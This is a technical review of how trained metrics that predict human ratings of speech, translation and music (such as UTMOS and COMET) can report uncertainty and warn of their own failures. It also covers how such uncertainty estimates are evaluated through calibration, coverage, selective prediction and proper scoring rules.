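# Failure Monitoring and Uncertainty Estimates for Trained Evaluation Metrics

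## Trained metrics and the human ratings they predict

A trained metric is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts how people would rate the output of a system that generates speech, translations, music or other media. Researchers build these models because human rating, the standard against which the field judges other methods, is slow and expensive, while a trained model can score any number of samples at little cost. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists trained metrics as one of five families of automatic evaluation. The other four count matching words, compare numerical representations of two texts, prompt a large language model to act as judge, or test particular skills on a benchmark. A trained metric learns from scores that people gave to earlier samples, so its predictions depend heavily on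 how those people did their rating.

According to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025), papers on speech generation now use these metrics as rigorous evidence that a system is good. The papers nearly always report a point estimate with no statement of its likely error.

### How people rate speech and translations

For speech, the usual rating is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear samples one at a time and rate some aspect of each, most often how natural it sounds, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Experimenters then average the ratings for one sample or for all of a system's samples. Scores produced by models are also called MOS. To prevent confusion, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* distinguishes between scores from listening tests and scores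 from models.

Much of the research on MOS prediction uses a single corpus, BVCC, named after the Blizzard Challenge and the Voice Conversion Challenge, two recurring competitions for synthetic speech. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, took 38 English samples from each of 187 systems, the oldest from 2008, for a total of 7,106 clips. They counted natural recordings among the systems. Eight listeners from a pool of 304 native Japanese speakers rated each clip. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, then set aside 4,974 clips for training and 1,066 each for development and testing, and kept some systems, speakers and listeners out of the training set.

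The listeners agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One system received almost as many 5s as 1s. Averaging hides this disagreement, because a clip with a mean of 3 may have eight ratings of 3, or four of 1 and four of 5. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning-based MOS Prediction Networks* (2022) makes the same observation about round averages in BVCC. Other corpora have even fewer ratings per clip. *MOS-Bench* (2024) found several that average two or fewer, and some clips with just one.

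BVCC includes clips that earlier competitions had already tested, so it also shows how much a MOS depends on the listening test that produced it. Old and new scores for whole systems correlated at 0.91 or better in every competition, but the absolute values still shifted, typically by 0.77 points for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge. Listeners judge a voice against the others in the test, and Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* that MOS values from different tests cannot be meaningfully compared.

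Human raters score machine translations in two main ways. In direct assessment, a rater gives a segment, usually a sentence, a number from 0 to 100. WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign, collected such scores for years, and they remain the most abundant training data for translation metrics (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, the rater instead marks each wrong stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity, from which the score is calculated. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster et al., 2021) assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a segment too garbled to annotate. A sentence with one major and two minor errors therefore scores 7, and a perfect sentence scores 0. The final score is the average over annotators, who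 were three professional translators in that study.

The two methods can disagree badly. For English to German, one of three human translations ranked last among ten entries in WMT's own ratings but third under MQM, behind only the other two human translations. Professional raters also disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

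### From ratings to a score

Training fits a function f to minimize the average of (f(x) − s̄)² over the rated samples, where x is a sample and s̄ is its mean rating. *LDNet* (2021) describes the training of MOSNet, an early predictor of speech ratings, this way. Because the formula uses only the mean rating, two clips with the same mean have the same target, whether or not their listeners agreed.

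A few thousand rated clips can't teach an untrained network much about sound. Cooper and colleagues trained MOSNet from scratch on BVCC and got a rank correlation of 0.18 with the listeners' ordering of systems, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then took wav2vec 2.0, an encoder pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, which turns audio into a sequence of vectors. They averaged those vectors, added one linear layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on the BVCC ratings, using absolute instead of squared error. The correlation rose to 0.94. A pretrained encoder with a small regression head has been the standard design since.

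*UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Tokyo, is a more elaborate version. It converts a clip to a fixed sampling rate and volume, then passes the waveform through wav2vec 2.0, which yields one vector for each short frame of audio. It attaches a code for the listener and a code for the listening test to every frame. A recurrent layer then processes the sequence in both directions, linear layers give each frame a score, and the average of these scores is the prediction. During training, the listener code stands for either a real person or an artificial "mean listener" whose target is the average rating. At scoring time there is no real listener, so the program uses the mean listener. Training minimises squared error, with no penalty inside a small tolerance, plus a term for pairs of clips that penalises a predicted difference far from the true one.

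The competition entry combined 17 such networks with 48 simpler regressors. According to *SAMOS* (2024), the widely used version is a single network without the component that processed a phonetic transcript.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) does the equivalent for translation. Suppose a system renders "Der Zug hat Verspätung" as "The train is late", and a human translator wrote "The train is delayed". COMET passes the three sentences separately through XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on text in many languages, and averages over the words to get one vector each for the source (s), the machine translation (h) and the human reference (r). It multiplies h entry by entry with s and with r, takes the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|, and joins these four results to h and r. A feed-forward network maps the combined vector to one number, and training minimises the squared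 error against the human score. The 2022 checkpoint that Zouhar and colleagues examine was trained on direct assessments and returns values between 0 and 1, which don't show whether "late" raised or lowered the score.

The same approach works for music with an even simpler setup. *MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) trained only about a million parameters on top of a frozen pretrained music encoder, using expert ratings of clips from 31 text-to-music systems. Additions such as a pairwise loss brought no meaningful gain.

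### Item level, system level and validation

A metric scores one clip or sentence at a time, which is called the item level ("utterance level" in speech papers, "segment level" in translation papers). Averaging those scores over all of a system's outputs gives a system-level score. Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human scores on samples outside the training set, at one or both levels, and the results can differ considerably between levels. MuQ-Eval's rank correlation with human ratings is 0.957 for systems and 0.838 for clips. For the single-network UTMOS without the transcript component, Saeki and colleagues report correlations of 0.936 for systems and 0.882 for clips on BVCC. The mean squared errors are 0.119 and 0.249, which give root-mean-square errors of about a third of a point for a system and half a point for a clip.

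Item-level translation scores have predicted human ratings less well. Rei and colleagues checked how often COMET gave the higher score to the translation that raters had preferred. For English to German, the version trained on MQM data reached a Kendall-type coefficient of 0.398, meaning it ordered about 70 per cent of pairs correctly. These were the easier pairs, because the WMT organisers leave out any two translations whose direct assessment scores are within 25 points of each other.

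Averaging favours the system level because errors on individual clips and disagreements among listeners partly cancel. *MOSNet* (2019) reports a test using ratings from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, in which the average ratings of 134 randomly chosen listeners were correlated with those of the full panel of 267. Over 1,000 draws, the correlation was about 0.8 for clips and much higher for systems. This suggests that a metric has limited room to do better than half the panel at predicting the full panel's ratings of individual clips.

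The VoiceMOS Challenge, the main competition for speech metrics, ranks entries chiefly by system-level Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the values. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that in practice people mostly want to know which system is better. However, a metric that scored every system exactly half a point too high would still have a perfect Spearman correlation. In 2022, the team that came first on this measure in the main track came fifth on squared error. Huang and colleagues found that on a separate track, which used Chinese speech from another listening test, correlations were higher overall than in the main track but squared errors spread over a wider range. Each of these figures describes a whole test set, so a user can't tell from a correlation of 0.94 which clips the metric got wrong.

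### Three quantities that a score might predict

A metric's score of 3.6 for a clip could be a prediction of the rating one listener would give, the mean rating of the eight people who took part in a particular test, or the mean over everyone who might have taken part under the same conditions. Nobody observes the last of these, the population mean. In *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*, Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018) treat the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of the ratings collected, as an estimate of it, with a standard error of S/√n, where S is the standard deviation of the ratings and n the number of listeners. With eight listeners and S of one point, the usual 95 per cent interval, based on Student's t-distribution, extends 0.84 either side of the MOS. For any clip that scored above 4.16, this interval would run past 5, the top of the scale, a defect of the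 standard method that they document.

An uncertainty statement has a different size for each target. Let σ² be the variance of listeners' ratings of the clip, and v the metric's expected squared error about the population mean. If the listeners are a random draw, independent of the metric's error, the expected squared gap between the score and the mean of k listeners is v + σ²/k. Take σ as 1 and a metric that is typically off by 0.3:

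| Target | Typical gap between score and target |
|---|---|
| One listener's rating (k = 1) | 1.04 |
| Mean of a panel of eight (k = 8) | 0.46 |
| Mean of all possible listeners | 0.30 |

"3.6, give or take 0.3" could thus be accurate about the population mean and far too confident about the next person to press play.

Researchers measure a metric's error against the panel mean because they don't have the population mean. With eight listeners per label and σ at 1, even a metric that predicted every population mean exactly would show a mean squared error of 0.125. The full UTMOS ensemble's clip-level mean squared error on BVCC was 0.165. The value of σ is an assumption, but a plausible one. Huang and colleagues list standard deviations between 0.83 and 1.02 for the five systems that competitors found hardest to predict, though those figures probably include some variation among clips. If σ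 is roughly 1, a large part of the metric's apparent error is noise in the labels.

Few metric developers state which target they mean. Delgado, Brendel and colleagues (2026) do so for an audio metric in *Ensemble-Based Perceptual Audio Quality Assessment with Confidence Intervals*. They train 50 small regressors on different resamplings of the data, stretch the spread of the 50 outputs to match the spread of real listeners' scores, and treat each output as an artificial listener. To imitate a test with L participants, they draw L of these at random, average them, and repeat this 4,000 times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the averages, and it narrows as L grows. They acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that resampled regressors behave like people.

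### Failure monitors

Two other kinds of uncertainty often appear alongside a metric's score, and neither measures the score's reliability. The first is the generator's uncertainty about its own output. A translation model assigns a probability to each word it produces, and low probabilities may accompany poor output, so they can be used to estimate quality. But that estimate can itself be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Mean Opinion Score Prediction* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to earlier speech research that derived quality from a pretrained model's uncertainty, because it left unknown how much confidence the estimates deserved.

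A test-set average also has sampling error. A developer who averages the scores of 38 clips would get a slightly different figure from another 38, and the difference shrinks as the number of clips grows. The metric's error does not necessarily shrink with more clips. If a metric overrates a certain type of synthetic voice by 0.4, ten thousand clips of that voice will produce a very narrow interval around a value that is 0.4 too high.

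A failure monitor is any signal, available without new human ratings, that warns that a metric's score may be wrong. Uncertainty estimates are one kind, and they give a spread or range for the score. Input detectors flag samples unlike those in the training data. Explanations show part of the basis for a score, for instance by marking the words that a translation metric treats as errors, much as an MQM rater would. A person has to check whether the marked words are actually wrong before the explanation can serve as a warning, while uncertainty estimates and input detectors can run unattended.

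Wang and colleagues built a mean opinion score (MOS) predictor for speech that estimates two kinds of uncertainty. It uses its estimate of rating noise, the disagreement among ratings that more training data would not remove, to withhold doubtful scores. It uses its estimate of model uncertainty, which comes from limited training data, to flag unfamiliar speech. As far as they knew in 2024, no earlier MOS predictor had estimated its uncertainty.

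## The case for reporting more than a score

Wang and colleagues built their predictor because they think users need to know how far to trust each score. The argument behind that view has five premises:

1. People use scores to decide which output or system is better.
2. A metric's error varies between items and between settings.
3. Neither the score nor a published average correlation shows where the error is large.
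4. Some signal that a program can compute predicts the error better than chance.
5. Acting on that signal is worth what it costs.

The argument needs all five, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Who has made the argument

Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, note that people use translation scores to compare systems and to decide on the fly whether a translation can go out or needs an editor. A single score can miss a critical mistake, especially in a complex or unfamiliar sentence. In one example, a system translated "That's not going to work" into Russian that means roughly "that's not willing to work". The human score was −0.815, on a standardised scale where 0 is about average, but COMET gave 0.586. Their modified COMET gave 0.149, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.92 to 1.22. For a correct translation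 of the same sentence, the interval was narrower, from 0.673 to 1.374. The wide interval contains the human score, but it also contains scores for very good translations, so it is only a reason for an editor to check the translation.

For speech, Wang and colleagues call the almost exclusive use of point estimates "a significant limitation" on using MOS predictors in the open world, where samples may differ from anything in the training data.

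In *Position: Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss uncertainty as part of a broader proposal. They describe three levels of responsible evaluation: metrics should reflect what a system can do, practices should allow fair comparison between papers, and evaluators should also examine consent, fairness and misuse. Uncertainty belongs to the first level. They write that MOS predictors are often inconsistent even on familiar kinds of speech and get worse on others, yet researchers use them on speech very unlike their training data. For instance, DNSMOS was trained on speech processed by noise-removal software, but researchers commonly use it to score synthetic voices.

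They ask authors to report uncertainty with predicted MOS, especially for unfamiliar kinds of speech. If a paper reports none, they say, readers shouldn't treat a small difference in predicted MOS as a real improvement. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the improvement, and it would make sense even if no good uncertainty estimate existed. They don't test any uncertainty estimates themselves. The paper also isn't a fully independent endorsement, because Hui Wang and Yong Qin co-wrote both it and the 2024 paper.

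Yang and colleagues also consider the complaint that extra measures would complicate evaluation, particularly in industry. They reply that technologies often diversify before they converge on stable practices. Error bars are simpler to defend because they show the uncertainty in a number that people already report. Other researchers also want explanations, and *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) objects that a single score has limited diagnostic value.

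### The evidence for each premise

Researchers increasingly use predicted MOS as a direct substitute for human evaluation, according to *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026). Scores also serve as cut-offs. *UtterTune* (2025), which presents a method for controlling pronunciation in synthetic speech, excluded samples from its automatic results if any system's version scored below 2.0 on UTMOSv2, a successor to UTMOS. The rule removed less than 2 per cent of samples, but a small error in the score could determine whether a clip near the cut-off was kept.

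To show that a metric's error varies, researchers need to measure it separately in several settings. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, did this without new human ratings. They made four damaged copies of each of more than 150,000 translations from 62 systems, using methods picked at random from a list of nine. The methods included removing a word, swapping two words, changing a name and asking a language model to add minor errors. A metric's local accuracy is the share of pairs within one context, such as the output of a single system, for which it scores the original above the damaged copy.

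Deviyani and Diaz found that local accuracy differed significantly between systems for all 14 metrics they tested. With so many comparisons, even a tiny variation would be significant, so the size of the test statistic is more informative. On the same chi-squared test, it was 703 for COMET, one of the steadiest metrics, and 19,875 for BLEURT, another trained metric. The ranking of the metrics also changed from system to system. But the ranking of speech recognition metrics hardly changed between speakers, although their accuracy did. Deviyani and Diaz suggest this is because a recording usually has one correct transcript and the metrics all measure similar things.

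For English to German, accuracy rose almost linearly with the quality of the original translation. The method explains part of this, as the paper acknowledges, because it is hard to make a bad translation noticeably worse. Some of the damaged copies may not be worse than the originals. In one example, the language model turned "John said he did not like the cake she baked" into "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made", and a metric that scores the second sentence higher isn't clearly wrong.

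Speech competitions, which use real listeners, show the opposite relationship between quality and error. In the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge, Huang and colleagues found that every team's errors were low on poor systems and tended to be higher on middling and good ones. Huang reports that the organisers of the 2024 challenge ran new listening tests on only the best systems in BVCC, from roughly the top half down to the top 6 per cent. Predictors ranked these systems much less accurately, a weakness that *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) also describes. Good systems are closer in quality, so the same error would disturb their order more, but that can't explain the larger errors in 2022. Error clearly varies, but its pattern in one medium is a poor guide to its pattern in another.

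An average hides this variation, as an invented example from Deviyani and Diaz shows. One metric has accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three contexts, and another has 0.7 in each. Both average 0.7, but in the third context the first metric is less accurate than a coin toss. Developers could publish results for each context, but users would still have to know which context resembled their own. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers, warn that the distance between a predictor's training data and a new domain may be hard to guess. The score itself gives some indication of the likely error. If errors are larger for good systems, a 4.2 is less reliable than a 1.8. A failure monitor should predict errors better than the score alone does.

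Testing whether a signal predicts error requires human ratings that the metric has not seen. The results so far are positive but uneven. Glushkova and colleagues found correlations between estimated uncertainty and actual error ranging from 0.015 to 0.477 on direct assessments, depending on the language pair and the method. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar clip, Wang and colleagues' signal would identify the unfamiliar one 64 to 77 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. This evidence is less direct because unfamiliar clips aren't always the ones that a metric gets wrong.

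Whether the signal is worth acting on depends both on facts about the resources it requires and on a judgement about how much mistakes matter. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) describes a version of COMET that predicts a score and its uncertainty together with no extra computation. Estimating uncertainty may, however, leave less rated data for training. In *ConformalMOS*, Elelu, Siegel and colleagues (2026) measured their predictor's errors on a tenth of BVCC's training clips, which they could otherwise have used for training.

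The best evidence that reporting confidence helps comes from a neighbouring field. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) studies large language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. Its method accepts a model's judgement only when confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80 per cent agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80 per cent agreement while still judging almost 80 per cent of the cases. Trained metrics need their own test, because they produce scores on a scale instead of choices between two options.

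### Two clips, scored 3.9 and 3.7

Suppose a developer has two versions of a clip, with predicted MOS of 3.9 and 3.7. Let the error bar e be the standard deviation of the metric's error. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the developer knows nothing else about the two versions. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2 × e, and the probability that the higher-scoring version is better is Φ(0.2 / (√2 × e)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

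| Error bar on each score | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability that the 3.9 clip is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 59% |

The metric has very probably found the better clip if its error bars are 0.1, but it does only a little better than chance if they are 0.6. Real predictors fall in between. The UTMOS ensemble's typical error on BVCC clips is about 0.4, and *Neural networks for Text-to-Speech evaluation* (2026) reports about the same for its predictors, against 0.62 for a human baseline. The BVCC figure includes noise from the panels of eight listeners. If ratings of a clip have a standard deviation of one point, the error without that noise is only 0.2, measured against the mean rating of all possible listeners. The 3.9 clip would therefore have a 64 per cent chance of getting the higher mean rating from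 new panels of eight, and a 76 per cent chance if all possible listeners rated both clips.

The figure in the last row also depends on what "error bar" means. If 0.6 were half the width of a 95 per cent interval instead of a standard deviation, the figure would be 68 per cent.

In every row the 3.9 clip is more likely to be the better one, so the error bars don't help a developer who has to pick one now. They help if the developer has another option, such as running a listening test. Suppose a test costs c and would show which clip is better, and choosing the worse clip costs L. The test is worth running if the probability of a wrong choice, multiplied by L, is more than c. If c is a fifth of L, the developer should accept the metric's choice when the error bars are 0.1 and the chance of being wrong is 8 per cent, and run the test when the error bars are 0.6 and the chance is 41 per cent.

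Error bars can also reverse a choice when they differ between clips. Say the developer needs a clip that listeners would rate at least 3.5. A clip that scores 3.9 with an error bar of 0.6 has a 75 per cent chance of meeting that standard, while one that scores 3.7 with an error bar of 0.1 has a 98 per cent chance, so the clip with the lower score is the safer choice. Glushkova and colleagues use the same kind of probability to find the translations most in need of an editor.

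### Objections and replies

Even if users need only rankings, the size of the score difference between two systems affects how reliable the ranking is. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), a large study of translation metrics, holds that a metric's most important job is to pick the better of two systems reliably, whatever the size of the difference. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of systems. It estimates that when two systems differ by 0.18 points on the 2022 version of COMET, with scores rescaled to 0–100, the metric agrees with the human ranking 60 per cent of the time. Agreement rises to 80 per cent at a difference of 0.56 points and 90 per cent at 0.94.

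The reliability of a score difference also depends on which systems are compared. A gain of 2 points on BLEU, a metric that counts matching word sequences, correctly identified the better system about 90 per cent of the time for successive versions of one system but only about 55 per cent for unrelated systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) had already found many large gaps in metric scores where human raters saw no significant difference. Even someone who wants only a ranking therefore needs to know how far to trust it, although for whole systems a table like Kocmi and colleagues' can provide this without any change to the metric. A ranking is not enough for applying cut-offs such as UtterTune's 2.0, which depend on the score's actual value.

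More seriously, a poor uncertainty estimate can give false assurance. Delgado and colleagues found that their nominal 95 per cent intervals for audio quality, even after calibration, contained the listeners' mean rating for only 33 to 82 per cent of items, depending on the dataset. Coverage was lowest in tests of audio codecs, which were unlike the training data. Someone who trusted those intervals might be worse off than someone who distrusted the score. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also reports intervals that fell short of their nominal coverage, and advises checking coverage before comparing widths.

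Developers can run that check on held-out ratings and publish the result. Even a badly scaled estimate may rank the most doubtful items first, which is enough to choose clips for a listening test, and Delgado and colleagues recommend using theirs this way. But this reply is weakest for unfamiliar inputs, where users most need the warning and the results of a check on familiar data may not apply. Elelu and colleagues give the danger of unseen acoustic conditions as one reason for their intervals, but they tested the intervals only on BVCC.

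Others would leave important cases to people. Cooper and colleagues still expect papers on speech synthesis to include a listening test or justify its absence. But people can't check everything. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) put the cost of expert annotation for translations at roughly 20 times that of their best automatic evaluators, which use large language models. Their experts agreed on which of two translations was better only about 75 per cent of the time, so one expert's opinion won't settle a close case. With a failure monitor, researchers can spend a limited budget for human ratings on the cases where the metric is most likely to be wrong.

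A final objection is that the effort might be better spent on a more accurate metric. The two goals don't always compete. Wang and colleagues' predictor had a mean squared error of 0.203, against 0.223 for the same kind of model trained without uncertainty. The model in *Multivariate Probabilistic Assessment of Speech Quality* (Cumlin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) matched the best point predictors while also estimating uncertainty for overall quality and four specific aspects, such as noisiness. A more accurate metric would still make some errors, and its users would still want to know where. The objection is stronger when data are scarce, because developers can't train on the rated clips they reserve for checking uncertainty. It is also stronger when a metric is so inaccurate that a correct interval would span most of the scale, because users would then gain more from a better metric than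 from knowing precisely how inaccurate the current one is.

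## What a useful uncertainty estimate must do

An uncertainty estimate can be right in two ways. Its size can match the size of the errors, so that a metric with a stated error of half a point is typically off by half a point. It can also be larger for scores with larger errors, so that users know which scores to distrust. An estimate can have one of these properties without the other, and many common tests check for only one.

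### Ten clips

Suppose a metric's absolute error is 0.2 on eight clips and 1.0 on two more. Its mean squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.232, and the square root of that is 0.48. Now take three invented estimates, each of which gives every clip a standard deviation:

- The constant estimate is 0.48 for all ten clips.
- The matched estimate is 0.2 for the eight good predictions and 1.0 for the two bad ones.
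- The shrunken estimate is a tenth of the matched one: 0.02 and 0.1.

The constant estimate is right on average but doesn't help a developer choose which clips to withhold. If she drops two at random, the expected mean squared error on the other eight is still 0.232. With the matched estimate she drops the two bad ones, and the error falls to 0.04. With the shrunken estimate she would drop the same two clips, but if she took its values literally, she would expect errors ten times too small.

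Glushkova and colleagues used this kind of constant as the baseline for their modified COMET, setting the variance to the metric's mean squared error on validation data. They found the baseline "surprisingly strong" on several tests.

### Tests of size

Calibration is agreement between the stated uncertainty and the errors that occur. Researchers measure it in two quite different ways and call both of them calibration error. Wang and colleagues sort clips into ten bins by stated uncertainty, then compare each bin's mean squared error with its mean stated variance:

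Calibration error by bins = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean squared error in bin b − mean variance in bin b|

Here N is the number of clips and n_b the number in bin b. Glushkova and colleagues don't group the items. They build an interval for every translation at each of 100 confidence levels γ, and find the share c(γ) of human scores that fall inside:

Calibration error by confidence level = average over γ of |c(γ) − γ|

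The constant and the matched estimate both score perfectly when checked by bins. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) makes the same objection to a related measure, which a constant equal to the average error passes even though it is clearly not very useful. The paper suggests also checking how much the estimates vary, by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This rules out a constant, but it can't distinguish the matched estimate from one that puts its two high values on the wrong clips, because both vary by the same amount.

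Confidence levels don't solve the problem. In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022) tested COMET with several kinds of uncertainty estimate on 16 language pairs. A constant estimate had an average calibration error of 0.019, the same as an ensemble of five separately trained models, and the best method lowered the error only to 0.013.

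Coverage is the same idea at a single confidence level, the share of clips whose human score y lies between the interval's lower limit l and upper limit u:

Coverage = (number of clips with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

Coverage should be close to 0.95 for a 95 per cent interval. Coverage does not measure width, and an interval from 1 to 5 contains every possible MOS. Researchers therefore also report sharpness, which is either the average width, Σ (u − l) / N, or the average variance. The choice matters because the constant and matched estimates have the same average variance, 0.232, but the matched intervals are a quarter narrower on average.

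Sharpness is not a useful criterion by itself, because an estimate could easily score best just by shrinking its variance. In Zerva and colleagues' results on MQM ratings, the ensemble had the smallest average variance of all the methods, 0.236 against 0.371 for the constant estimate, but the worst negative log-likelihood, which penalises overconfidence. On unfamiliar text, they treat higher variance as better, since a good estimate should widen there.

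### Tests of order

The simplest check on whether uncertainty is higher where the metric is more wrong is the correlation between the two:

r = correlation of σ with |y − ŷ|

where ŷ is the predicted score and σ its stated standard deviation. Zerva and colleagues treat this as their main test. Their best average results were 0.254 on direct assessments and 0.311 on MQM ratings, which look poor until one works out what is achievable. A standard deviation describes the spread of possible errors, and the actual error is one draw from that spread. If the matched standard deviations were exactly right and the errors were normally distributed, the correlation would be about 0.66. If half the clips had a true standard deviation of 0.4 and half 0.6, it would be about 0.25. A low correlation may therefore mean that the estimate is bad, or that the metric is about equally reliable on everything.

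Even a very high correlation between a model's uncertainty estimates and the size of its errors doesn't show whether a given prediction is too high or too low. Glushkova and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that a model with such a correlation could correct its own predictions.

Selective prediction tests the order more directly. The tester withholds the share α of clips with the highest uncertainty and recalculates the error on the set K that remains:

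Error after selective prediction = Σ (y − ŷ)² over K / number of clips in K

If listeners rate the withheld clips and their ratings replace the metric's scores, the error should be calculated over all the clips, which gives 0.032 in the example. Withholding clips without replacing their scores can distort a comparison of systems. If most of the withheld clips come from one system, that system's average will be based on the clips that were easiest to score.

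The result also depends on α. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that covers every value of α. For each value, the formula takes the mean absolute error that remains, subtracts the error that would remain if the tester had withheld the items with the largest actual errors, and divides the difference by the error on the full set. The area under the resulting curve is 0 for a perfect ordering and has no fixed upper limit.

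They recommend this area over rank correlation, which they found unstable and often near zero. But in one of their experiments, an ensemble had an almost perfect area of 0.007 and a rank correlation of −0.04. An estimate that sorts varied errors almost perfectly should have a rank correlation close to 1, so the calculation may contain a mistake.

For detection, the usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen item of the kind sought has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen other item, with ties counting half:

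AUC = P(σ_sought > σ_other) + ½ P(σ_sought = σ_other)

An uncertainty estimate may be used to find unfamiliar inputs or bad predictions. For bad predictions, somebody has to decide how large an error counts as bad, and the AUC may change with that decision. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the target items are, but the number of false alarms does. Wang and colleagues' best AUC for unfamiliar speech was 0.77. If uncertainties in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 70 per cent of the unfamiliar clips would also flag 30 per cent of the familiar ones. If one clip in a hundred were unfamiliar, only about 2 per cent of the flagged clips would be unfamiliar.

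None of the three tests of order depends on the size of the estimate. The shrunken estimate passes them all.

### Proper scoring rules

Some measures take account of size and order together. The most common is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the average over clips of

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

The first term grows when the error is large compared with σ, and the second grows with σ, so the sum is higher when σ is either too small or too large for the error. An error of 1.0 adds 12.5 to the first term if σ was 0.2, but only 0.5 if σ was 1.0.

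A proper scoring rule grades a forecast against what happened, in such a way that nobody can expect a better grade by stating anything other than the true probabilities. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, does not meet this condition. A developer could reach 90 per cent coverage by giving nine clips in ten an interval from 1 to 5 and the tenth an interval of zero width, which will almost always miss.

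The interval score is a proper scoring rule for intervals. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss. For 95 per cent intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the human score and the nearer limit. The paper also describes the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole stated distribution with the observed value. This score equals the absolute error when a metric gives only a point estimate, so it can compare metrics that report uncertainty with those that don't.

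On the ten clips, the three estimates score as follows:

| Test | Constant | Matched | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error by bins | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error by confidence level | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Average width of 95% intervals | 1.89 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with absolute error | 0 (by convention) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error without the two most uncertain clips | 0.232 (expected) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
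| AUC for the two bad clips | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.69 | 0.13 | 47.3 |
| Interval score | 2.34 | 1.41 | 11.72 |

Apart from the two proper rules, coverage is the only measure on which the matched estimate alone comes first, and an interval from 1 to 5 for every clip would have done equally well on it. Calibration error by confidence level is lower for the constant estimate than for the matched one. This is partly because every error in the example is exactly one matched standard deviation, whereas under a normal distribution about a third of errors would be larger and the rest smaller.

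Proper rules have drawbacks too. A negative log-likelihood of 0.13 means nothing by itself, because the value depends on the rating scale. A few confident mistakes can also dominate the average. The Gaussian version assumes a single peak, which may not suit a clip that listeners rated either 1 or 5. It also depends on both the quality of the uncertainty and the accuracy of the score. On direct assessments, Zerva and colleagues' ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood, although its uncertainty correlated less with its errors than most other methods' did. Its scores were also the most accurate, which probably helped.

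### Right on average, wrong for a group

A metric's 90 per cent intervals can have the right coverage overall but not in each language. If they contain the human score for 760 of 800 sentences in one language and 140 of 200 in another, overall coverage is 90 per cent, but coverage in the second language is 70 per cent. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that the coverage of COMET's intervals varied between language pairs and between levels of translation quality. The calibration error of Zerva and colleagues' constant also varied between language pairs, averaging 0.019 but ranging from 0.005 (English to Czech) to 0.032 (English to German). Because calibration error uses absolute differences, those figures don't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

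Splitting by quality is likely to matter for speech because predictors tend to make smaller errors on poor systems. A constant error bar would therefore be too wide for poor systems and too narrow for good ones. Binning by stated uncertainty can't reveal this, since every clip would fall in the same bin.

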